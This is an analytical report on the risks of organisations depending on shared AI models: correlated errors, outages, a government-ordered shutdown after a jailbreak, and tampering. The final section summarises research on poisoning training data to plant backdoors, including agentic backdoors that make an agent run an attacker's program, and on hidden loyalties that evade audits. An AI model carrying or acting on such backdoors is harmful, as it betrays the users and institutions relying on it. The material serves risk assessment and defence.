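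These figures probably overstate how much the models' flaws have in common. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so errors can correlate just because some events surprise everyone. Two people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. But the models also shared a bias, since all three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes". The crowd of human forecasters on the same website was much more accurate, so at least some of the models' shared error was probably avoidable.

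In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had copies of a small Meta model bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The error correlation between copies was 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The ten-copy market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Raising the number of copies from five to 40 made no clear difference.

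Four small models from different developers were less correlated with each other than copies of one model were. Their average correlation was 0.40, so ten such forecasters would be worth about 2.2 independent ones. Telling copies of one model to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, did almost as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which may have raised all these correlations.

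### Are better models more alike?

Better models make fewer mistakes, but two studies suggest that the mistakes they still make are more alike, so the problem may not fade as models improve.

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even after controlling for whether the same company made them. On Helm, sharing a company raised this agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the rate rose by more than 13 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and higher accuracy added about 5.

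Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in trading decisions. Before running the simulated market described earlier, they gave seven models 64 scenarios with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then measured how correlated the rest was across all 21 pairs of models. The correlation rose with the models' general capability, but whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of such models could remove only about half of the leftover variation, so the effective number of independent models is at most about two.

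This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Seven models can form only a few pairs from the same company, so the test could easily have missed an effect of having the same provider. Some of the leftover behaviour may also have been a sensible response to a trend or an analyst's view rather than an error.

Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in their coding study, where stronger models failed in more distinctive ways and weaker ones had more failures in common. The disagreement may come from the tasks. As models improve on multiple-choice tests, they stop missing the easy questions, and those they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer, whereas a program can go wrong in many more ways. For now, a buyer can't safely assume that two leading models are either more or less independent than two mediocre ones.

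### Why models make the same mistakes

Researchers have proposed several reasons why models from different companies might fail together, and these probably act in combination. The most obvious is that companies train their models on much of the same public text. If that text contains a false claim about a drug, or hardly mentions a rare poisoning, every model may learn the same error or have the same gap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, points out that companies also build models from common bases and train them on each other's outputs. It concludes that different vendor labels are weak evidence that models are independent.

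Preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards the answers that people or other models rate more highly, may be another reason models fail together. In something close to a controlled experiment, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. It does not show that the training makes different companies' models more alike, although that would be plausible if the companies reward similar answers.

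Some of the correlation comes from the task. Knight and Leveson's students had no common training data in the modern sense, but they made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models seem to err together. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a study of rough numerical estimates. The answer key had possible mistakes in 5.5% of items, and removing those items changed the models' shared error by only about 5%. The study also found that models from the same family were not noticeably more correlated than models from different families.

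Finally, models can fail together because they receive the same false information, as in the simulated market. With neutral commentary, every trade by the models pushed the price in the right direction. With false commentary, only 42% to 68% did. Each market contained just one family of language models, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues' theory suggests it would have helped little, because mixing families removes only the errors that come from the models, not those that come from a shared source. For example, the same wrong laboratory result would mislead two hospitals even if they used different models.

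### What the studies leave untested

All of these results come from models older or smaller than the best ones on sale in December 2026. Most of Kim and colleagues' models date from 2024 or earlier, Spiro's three are of a similar age, and Begin and colleagues worked mainly with models small enough to run on one good computer. Today's leading models may be more alike than these figures suggest if correlation rises with capability, or less alike if the coding result is the better guide.

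Multiple-choice questions are another weakness because they leave a model only a few ways to be wrong, so two models that err will often choose the same option. In open-ended work, such as writing a treatment plan, two wrong answers could differ in ways that a reader would notice. The studies of code, forecasts and numerical estimates show that errors are also correlated outside multiple-choice tests, but they do not measure how often two free-text answers contain the same dangerous mistake.

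Perhaps the largest gap in the evidence concerns rare failures. Researchers need many errors to measure a correlation, so they choose questions that models often get wrong. A hospital cares more about the one case in 1,000 that a normally reliable model misjudges, and the correlation in such cases could be quite different. Results from Nogueira and colleagues hint that it may be higher. On unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what a program must accept, 72% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. But their tests included more unusual inputs, which made any overlap easier to detect and may explain part of the difference.

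None of these studies used records from a working hospital, dispatch centre or military headquarters, so applying a correlation of 0.4 or 0.77 to such places is an educated guess.

### What a useful second check needs

A buyer can measure whether two models fail independently instead of guessing. Suppose a hospital runs both models on 10,000 past cases whose correct diagnoses it knows, and each model is wrong on 200 of them. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about four cases. If both are wrong on 80, the error correlation is about 0.39, and the second model correctly diagnoses only 120 of the 200 cases the first one gets wrong.

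The comparison would still catch some of the other 80 mistakes, because the two models would give different wrong answers. If the models agree 60% of the time when both err, as on Helm, 48 mistakes would go undetected. The comparison would flag the other 152 of the first model's 200 mistakes. It would also flag 120 cases in which only the second model was wrong, so staff would have to settle 272 disagreements in all. The hospital could use these figures to decide whether the comparison is worthwhile, given the staff time available and the harm each mistake could do.

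The hospital would have to repeat the test whenever either provider changed its model, and include as many unusual cases as it could find. It also should not pick the two most accurate models by default. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent, and shows that a less accurate but more varied group can do better if they are not. Accuracy can still outweigh variety. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market, firms hired the best people when they used the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random.

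Tieman and Markou suggest a way to narrow the choice of models before such a test. They used a compression program, which shrinks files by finding repeated patterns, to measure the overlap between patterns in two models' ordinary writing. After correcting for how often each character appeared, they found that models with fewer shared patterns tended to fail together less on unrelated exams. The excess of shared mistakes was about half as large for the most different pairs as for the most similar. The link was modest once they accounted for capability and similarity of meaning, and they did not test whether choosing models this way makes a system safer. The method could help a buyer decide which models to try, but it can't replace a test on the buyer's own cases.

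No practical test can prove that two models almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* made this argument about separately written programs at NASA. A hospital, for example, would have to test two models on about three million representative cases, with no joint failures, to be 95% confident that they fail together less than once in a million cases. It therefore makes sense to add a different kind of check for the most serious decisions, one whose errors have different causes from the models' errors.

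A fixed rule can block any dose above a safe limit, however persuasive the model's reasoning. A sensor or laboratory test can supply evidence that the model has never processed. For the contaminated drug, a blood test for the poison would be more useful than a fifth opinion from another language model, because the test does not depend on how often the poisoning appears in training data. These checks have faults too, but there is much less reason to expect them to fail on the same patient as the models.

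Trained people can provide such a check if they form a view before they see the model's answer. Otherwise automation bias can lead them to approve the model's errors. Even then, human judgement is not fully independent of the models, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters tended to be biased on the same subjects as the models, although the comparison covered only five subject areas. A doctor who examines the patient has an advantage over a colleague who reads the same notes as the model, because the examination adds new information.

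The system also needs a safe response when the two channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their results differed too much, because the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. Swedish railways responded to a disagreement by turning the signals red, which stopped the trains. An emergency department can't safely stop and wait, because a patient may die of the delay. It has to decide in advance who settles a disagreement, and make sure that person has the time and evidence to do so.

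## Outages and withdrawn access

Buying a second model is also the usual precaution against losing the first altogether. However, a model that runs on a provider's computers depends on a lot of equipment that other models may also need.

### What lies between a doctor and a remote model

When a doctor dictates a note, her hospital's software first checks her identity and permissions through an identity system. The recording then crosses the hospital's network and the public internet, often through a company such as Cloudflare that filters and forwards traffic for many websites. It arrives in a cloud region, a group of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs in one area. There the provider's model service checks the hospital's account, queues the request and passes it to specialised chips that hold a copy of the model. The finished note comes back the same way.

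All five layers have to work at once, so small risks add up. If each layer works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the doctor gets an answer about 99.5% of the time (0.999⁵).

| Layer that fails | What the doctor notices | Who else may lose service |
|---|---|---|
| Identity system | She cannot log in | Everyone who logs in through it, whatever model they use |
| Network | Requests time out | Every service whose traffic takes the same path, including rival models |
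| Cloud region | Parts of the software freeze or stop | Every organisation with software in that region |
| Model service | Error messages or long waits | The provider's other customers, often on all its models |
| Chips | Long waits, then refusals | Every provider with models in the same data centre |

Only a fault in the model service itself reliably stays with one provider.

### Outages in 2025 and 2026

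Faults in the model service are common and usually short. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic's models returned errors for 1 hour 18 minutes, according to *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) by IsAIDownNow, a site that tracks AI outages. The fault affected Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and others at the same time, so a hospital that kept one Claude model as the backup for another would have had trouble with both. Two days later, ChatGPT returned errors for 4 hours 24 minutes, according to IsAIDownNow's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026). Not all users got errors, so these figures measure how long each service was unreliable, which is longer than most users went without it.

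OpenAI had a longer outage on 10 June 2025, which it attributed to a routine operating-system update that disconnected many of its GPU servers from their network. ChatGPT was slow or failing for more than ten hours. On 20 October 2025, an outage began in one of Amazon's cloud regions when two automatic processes that maintain internet addresses interfered with each other. This left a widely used database with no address, so other software could not find it. The AI search service Perplexity was among the many services that went down, and Amazon took about 15 hours to restore everything.

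A month later, ChatGPT and Claude became unreachable for many users at the same time, although neither company's models had failed. Cloudflare, which forwarded traffic for both, traced the fault to one of its own files, which had grown past a size limit and crashed the forwarding software. Most traffic flowed again after about three hours. On 8 April 2026, a smaller network fault cut access to several Microsoft services for 27 minutes because an outside network company had changed its settings, according to a Microsoft notice in Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Office Workers Cut Off From Email and Chat* attributes a much longer outage of Microsoft's office software, Microsoft 365, from 31 August to 3 September 2026, to a faulty setting in its core authentication system.

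Another Microsoft outage, which began on 12 November 2026, shows the effects on critical users most clearly. A process that sets up secure connections became overloaded, and some email servers stopped responding. Others dropped out after failing automated health checks, which left too few servers for the normal load. Microsoft warned that restarted servers could fail again once users returned, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft 365 outage continues as company sees limited recovery in services* (2026).

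The Microsoft outage disrupted services for more than 18 hours, according to Jolyen (2026), *Microsoft Restores Services After Global Outage Disrupts Outlook, Teams and Copilot*. Engadget's *Microsoft services are returning after an outage* reports that it affected calls to emergency services, court systems and schools, and that British pharmacists warned of delays to some prescriptions. These reports show that the outage reached critical users, but they don't measure the harm to them.

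The email failure also disrupted AI products from three companies. Microsoft's Copilot had trouble loading chats and reaching users' messages and files. OpenAI and Anthropic reported faults in the connectors their assistants use to read Microsoft 365 data. A ministry that had bought all three assistants would still have had none that could reliably read its email.

Rival models can also fail at the same time. On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude and SpaceXAI's model Grok began to fail within minutes of each other, and ChatGPT followed a little over an hour later. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' incident records and found that all three had problems at once for 93 minutes. The time when a typical user could use none of them was probably no longer than that, since a company may keep an incident open after most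 of its customers have regained access.

The cause remains uncertain. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* reports that SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis data centre and apologised to unnamed "compute partners". According to ITPro, Anthropic has a contract to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. It is therefore plausible that Claude and Grok went down for the same reason, though Anthropic mentioned only infrastructure problems and also uses several other companies' equipment. OpenAI blamed a routing error. Some users guessed that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but CircleID found no proof of any shared failure behind the three outages. If the Memphis site did cause both the Claude and Grok outages, customers who bought both services as a precaution were partly relying on one site.

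### What a backup is worth

A service with 99.5% uptime is unavailable for 0.005 × 8,760 hours, or about 44 hours, each year. Two such services that fail independently would both be down for 0.005² of the time, which is only 13 minutes a year. But suppose a fifth of each one's downtime comes from causes that hit both. The beta-factor model, borrowed earlier from nuclear engineering, then gives

Joint downtime = 8,760 × [0.2 × 0.005 + (0.8 × 0.005)²] ≈ 8.9 hours a year

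Shared causes account for nearly all of this downtime, and coincidental failures add about eight minutes. Halving the shared fraction would save more than four hours a year. A buyer should therefore ask a second provider where its models run and whose network and login system they use before asking for higher uptime.

Three independent services with 99.5% uptime would all be down together for about four seconds a year. The 93-minute joint outage on 3 September is hard to reconcile with independence, even if all three services are a good deal less reliable than assumed. One morning isn't enough to establish what fraction of their downtime is shared, but it does make it unsafe to assume that none is.

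Slow switching can cause more downtime than outages with a shared cause. If the 44 hours are spread over 40 outages of a little over an hour each, and staff need 20 minutes each time to notice the fault and move to the other model, they lose about 13 hours a year. An automatic switch that takes one minute would reduce that to 40 minutes.

### The CrowdStrike precedent

Annual averages don't show whether downtime was scattered or continuous. Forty-four hours spread over a year would be a nuisance to a hospital, but 44 hours in a row would be an emergency, particularly if neighbouring hospitals were down too. The best measurements of a sudden failure across many hospitals come from a failure of ordinary software in July 2024.

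CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 it sent its customers an automatic update. The update made the software look for a 21st item of data where only 20 existed, which crashed the computer. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed, fewer than 1% of those running Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed computers could not download the correction, so technicians had to delete the faulty file from each one by hand.

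Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their internet-facing services and recording which ones stopped responding. Of 2,232 hospitals, 759 (34%) lost at least one service that day. The researchers counted 1,098 interrupted services and identified 239 as directly involved in patient care, such as access to health records. Most came back within six hours.

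Such scans detect that a service has stopped but not why. Microsoft's cloud had a separate fault at about the same time, which may explain some of the losses. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked their findings with the hospitals. Scans from outside also miss outages in internal systems, such as a ward's own computers. The study did not measure harm to patients.

The 2024 CrowdStrike failure disrupted a third of the hospitals, although it affected fewer than 1% of Windows machines, because CrowdStrike's customers were mostly large organisations. A model provider with a modest share of the public market could have a similar reach. An AI outage would usually be easier to repair, since the provider can restart its service centrally without anyone visiting each ward. Hospitals that run a model on their own computers could still be vulnerable if an outside company can change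 those computers all at once, as CrowdStrike could with the local machines that crashed.

### The June 2026 order

In an outage, the provider is trying to restore the service. When a provider or government withdraws access, the model may still be working, but users have to wait for someone to reverse the decision.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either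 model inside or outside the United States.

The government had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the directive took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that all these customers shared one cloud service, which made selective enforcement impractical. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone that night, which is why some accounts describe a restriction and others a shutdown.

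The letter gave no details of the security concern. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials told Anthropic they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. There may also have been a fear that a group linked to China would use the jailbreak to gain access to Mythos's abilities, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* notes that this claim comes from anonymous sources.

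Anthropic complied but objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave access to no unusual capabilities. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and all eight could reproduce the demonstration. It argued that recalling models on such grounds across the industry would essentially stop new releases. Anthropic accepted that the state should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

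These tests come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, though it also reported that government researchers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Critics thought Anthropic had invited the order. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, it should expect a government to believe it.

The shutdown hit a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Because the model had launched only three days earlier, few of those hospitals can have used it for anything that patients depended on. Some organisations may not have known they were using it. National Law Review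 (2026) advised companies to look for the model inside sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows, especially where software adopts the newest model by default.

Foreign users waited longest to regain access. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, with a limit on subscribers' use in the first week. Foreign organisations in the Mythos programme were still waiting for approval. The restored Fable 5 also behaved a little differently, because its new filter, which blocks the reported jailbreak, also stops harmless coding requests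 more often and passes them to an older model.

The reaction among US allies was sharp, though much of it came from people outside government. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, said that AI capability was now the central question for defence and national security. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) concluded that the "kill switch" was no longer hypothetical and called for European computing power and frontier models. Businesses seem to have been less prepared than officials. Marc Warner, chief technology officer of the consultancy Accenture, said that almost nobody had taken a US cut-off seriously until then and that no alternative was ready (Birchall, 2026, *This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be*).

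The case is strong evidence of how quickly and widely access can end. Customers lost both models within about seven hours of a letter they had not seen, and a rule aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too. The order was lifted after 18 days, roughly the downtime a service with 99.5% uptime would have in ten years. A foreign hospital with a second American provider would have kept running this time, since the order named only one company's models. But if other models could do what Fable 5 did, as Anthropic maintained, the government could have applied the same reasoning to them.

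The episode is much weaker evidence of how much harm a cut-off does. The models were three days old, and Anthropic's older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, so most customers only had to go back to what they had used the week before. Nobody had to replace a model that had shaped a year of training, staffing and software. US agencies were closer to that position in February, when the president told them to stop using Anthropic's technology, but Harris and Cho note in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that he gave some agencies six months to phase it out. The effect of suddenly losing a deeply embedded model, with no older version to return to, remains untested.

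### What a working fallback requires

A hospital needs different fallbacks depending on how long it loses access to its AI model. Manual procedures have to cover the first minutes, and a second provider can cover hours or days. A model running on the hospital's own computers may have to cover weeks if a government has cut off every provider the hospital could otherwise use.

Switching to a second provider takes more than a contract, because the two models may expect requests in different formats, respond differently to the same instructions and have permission to see different records. Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow to test whether employees can finish the same task without asking for new access, rewriting their instructions or waiting for an engineer. National Law Review adds that organisations should check whether the substitute meets their rules on data handling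 and validation before they reroute work to it. A hospital that leaves this check until an outage must either send patient data to an unapproved model or work without a model.

The hospital also needs some assurance that the fallback model will have enough capacity, because other customers will be switching too. Its software should record which model produced each answer, since a fallback that takes over without notice may make mistakes that staff are not used to looking for.

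A locally run open-weight model protects against more kinds of loss, as long as it can work without outside services. If it checks a licence over the internet, or staff log in through the same cloud identity system they use for everything else, it will fail along with the service it is meant to replace. The hospital can test this by unplugging its outside connection for an hour. It also needs enough chips for its busiest shift, someone on site who can restart the system, and control over updates so that it can try each one on a few machines first. A small local model will probably be worse than the best remote one, but it may be good enough to transcribe notes and summarise records. Staff should know in advance which tasks it must not do.

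Manual procedures need information that staff can get without the failed system. An emergency dispatcher needs printed question cards and a paper map, and a ward needs a recent list of its patients and their medicines. Staff also need another way to learn what has happened and to reach each other. During a Microsoft outage in January 2026, the company's status page also appeared to fail, according to The Stack (2026). A hospital that planned to announce its fallback by email could not have done so during the November email failure. Somebody on every shift must have the authority to declare the model unavailable, or staff may spend the first half hour trying to use it.

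A paper fallback works only if enough people can use it. Suppose a dispatch centre handles 600 calls a day with 20 staff who use an AI assistant, and each would handle a third fewer calls without it. In an outage, the centre could answer only 400 calls a day. It would need ten more trained people at short notice, or a rule for deciding which 200 calls can wait. The centre probably had those ten people before it bought the assistant. Whoever approved letting them go may have counted the savings without noticing that they were also the fallback.

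The US air traffic system, which has long planned for equipment failures, had to use its fallback on 13 November 2026. Excess traffic overwhelmed old equipment and made the telecommunications network unstable at 17 of 22 main control centres, with nearly 3,500 aircraft in the air. The Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the country for 4 hours 45 minutes. Controllers and pilots used the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked to safely land the aircraft already in the air, and critical military, police and emergency flights continued. Although the fallback worked, thousands of flights were cancelled that day. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives two counts, about 9,100 and about 12,500.

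That response relied on staff who could still work with less equipment, a safe way to reduce the workload and an agreed list of flights that could not wait. A hospital can't stop patients arriving as easily as an airport can stop departures, but it can postpone planned operations and keep staff free for emergencies. Skills are harder to arrange on the day of an outage, because a dispatcher who has questioned callers only with an assistant's prompts will be slow without them. Staff therefore need regular shifts in which they work unaided.

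Drills show whether all this works. In a useful drill, the hospital cuts off the model without warning during an ordinary shift, with a supervisor ready to restore it if a patient is at risk, and records how long staff take to notice, switch and return to a safe pace. Neighbouring hospitals should sometimes hold the drill together, because each one's plan may assume that the other can take its patients. Hospitals should also practise returning to the model. Microsoft restored its services in stages in November because demand was high enough to threaten the recovering servers. A hospital must also enter hours of paper notes into its records before the model starts reading them again, or the model will have no record of medicines that staff noted only on paper.

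## Tampering with a widely used model

A model that an adversary has altered may still answer nearly every request correctly, so the tampering may go unnoticed. A fallback is little help in that case.

### Why attackers would choose the shared model

An attacker who alters a model that 200 hospitals use can reach all of them, while one who breaks into a single hospital's computers has to start almost from scratch at the next. Even if attacking the provider takes 50 times as much effort as attacking one hospital, the effort per hospital is only a quarter as large. Each new customer makes the model a more attractive target, but doesn't make an accidental bug more likely.

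*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario set in 2028, when a few AI coding assistants write most new American software. Chinese intelligence officers corrupt the training data of one assistant, which then adds subtle security holes, but only to code that looks American. The company finds out nine months later. By then nobody can tell the safe code from the unsafe, and the country has to rewrite years of software. The scenario is hypothetical and assumes that every step of the attack succeeds. Still, it shows that tampering can cause lasting damage that an outage does not, because replacing the model would not repair the work it had already done.

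Attackers also have reasons not to tamper with a widely used model. A state that is caught risks retaliation, and the model's many users might notice odd behavior. An attacker can make detection less likely by having the model misbehave only for chosen victims.

An adversary could exploit a shared model in four main ways:

| What the adversary does | Access needed | Would a second company's model help? |
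|---|---|---|
| Corrupts training data | Often none inside the provider | Only if its training data do not contain the same corrupted text |
| Alters the model or its instructions | A position inside the provider, or a break-in | Yes, if it is a truly separate model |
| Feeds many deployments the same misleading input | Control of something the models read | Only if it reads other sources or reacts differently |
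| Steals the model to study its weaknesses | A break-in or a disloyal employee | Only if it lacks the same weaknesses |

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can poison a model's training data by publishing text on the public web, where developers get much of their pretraining material. In most experiments the aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

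Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would have protected the largest models because their datasets are enormous. Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to plant a backdoor by mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

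The backdoor only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, which a doctor would notice at once. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier research had found harder to implant. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

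A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that can run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor, which made an agent issue a command to run the attacker's program, survived the clean training. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and the trigger occurred naturally in the victim's own work, the largest model (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test requests, and the smallest (0.6 billion) did so on 13.1%. A rare trigger that the attacker had to supply was much less effective, at 10.5% for the largest model.

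However, 0.1% of the text came to about half a million documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents, the rare trigger worked on just 1.4% of requests. The 2025 result therefore does not fully apply to dangerous actions. An attacker may need far more documents for those, or have to accept a backdoor that seldom works. In a model with millions of users, such a backdoor could still do a lot of damage.

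Planted text also has to get past the filters that developers use to clean their data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this for public comments on websites and estimated that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. Because the web is so large, that would still affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one modern training set. The estimate comes from one openly published filtering process, and the leading companies may filter more strictly.

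Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. All the models picked up the bias, but later training on clean conversations removed more of it from the larger ones. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that backdoors worked better in larger models. This may be because a general bias shows up in ordinary answers, where ordinary training can correct it, while a backdoor stays dormant during clean training. Both studies used models far smaller than today's best, so their trends may not hold for those models.

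Banerjee and Aarne report one case outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. The source is an account Pliny co-wrote, so the case is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

### Alteration from inside the provider

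An insider can plant text in the training data without relying on it to get past the filters. Most of the data for later training is private, and Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably check it less rigorously than public text. They are also concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

Changing the model's standing instructions would be simpler still. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions for all users in one night to contain the sycophancy fault, and a malicious change could spread just as quickly. An intruder might also replace the whole model with a poisoned copy. Comparing the copy's digital fingerprint with the approved file's would reveal the swap, but it wouldn't reveal tampering that happened before approval.

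Armed forces usually deal with this kind of risk through traceability, keeping records of how every part of a system was made. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that commercial foundation models cannot meet this standard because nobody outside the company can trace all the data or all the people who labelled and scored it. It suggests that military systems may need models built separately from commercial ones. This would remove some unknown contributors, but insiders could still tamper with a military model.

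### The same misleading input for everyone

An adversary can also tamper with the material a model retrieves instead of the model itself. A forged drug-safety notice on a website that many hospitals' assistants consult could mislead all of them in one morning, even if they ran on different models, much as false commentary misled the AI traders in the simulated market. Anthropic describes an attack that combines the two methods, in which someone places a backdoor's trigger on websites so that poisoned models become unusable when they retrieve those pages.

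An attack "transfers" if an input designed to mislead one model also works on another. In 2023, researchers found that some text that defeated the safeguards of open-weight models also defeated those of commercial models. Khlaaf and colleagues went further a year later, writing that it is always possible to construct attacks that transfer across all existing models. Companies have since replaced the commercial models tested in 2023 several times, so the 2023 result is poor evidence about current ones.

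The 2026 poisoning experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that a weakness could spread without an attack having to transfer from one model to another, but they covered only one model family, so they are not conclusive. Graf and colleagues note that one web archive, Common Crawl, supplies 97% of the documents in one open training set and all of those in two others. Developers who use the same archive can take in the same poisoned data. The leading companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of it overlaps.

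### Stealing a model to find its weaknesses

A thief who copies a model's parameters can test attacks on the copy as often as they like without the provider monitoring for suspicious requests. An attack that works on the copy should also work on the original, unless the provider has added separate filters. The thief could therefore use the copy to prepare an attack on every organisation that uses the model.

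In "distillation", a company copies a model's abilities by training its own model on the original's answers. In July 2026, US officials accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude and ChatGPT and called it "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which might have made distillation cheaper. A distilled model only imitates the original, so it is less reliable for rehearsing an attack than a stolen copy.

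Attackers and defenders alike can download an open-weight model and study it freely, without having to steal it. The Record reports that after an attack on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, the company's security team found that commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands. The team used an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

### Why ordinary tests miss tampering

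If a trigger appears in one request in a million, a hospital that tests the model on 10,000 typical cases has only a 1% chance of including it. Even then, a single wrong answer would lower the score by just 0.01 percentage points. If the trigger is a phrase that no patient record contains, the chance of including it is practically zero.

Hu and colleagues compared poisoned and clean models on standard tests. At the largest size, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. A high score on these tests therefore gives a buyer almost no evidence about whether a model is poisoned, and adding more questions of the same kind would not help.

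Questioning a model about its hidden aims does not work well either. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user already held certain extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met this condition and almost never otherwise. They then tried five ways to draw out this loyalty. None succeeded unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured, and even then the best result was 17%.

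Tools that examine a model's internals or search for its trigger are more promising. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that the scanner works on larger, leading models. The scanner also relies on poisoned models outputting traces of the trigger when they generate text without a prompt. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on a different backdoor and found that only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor.

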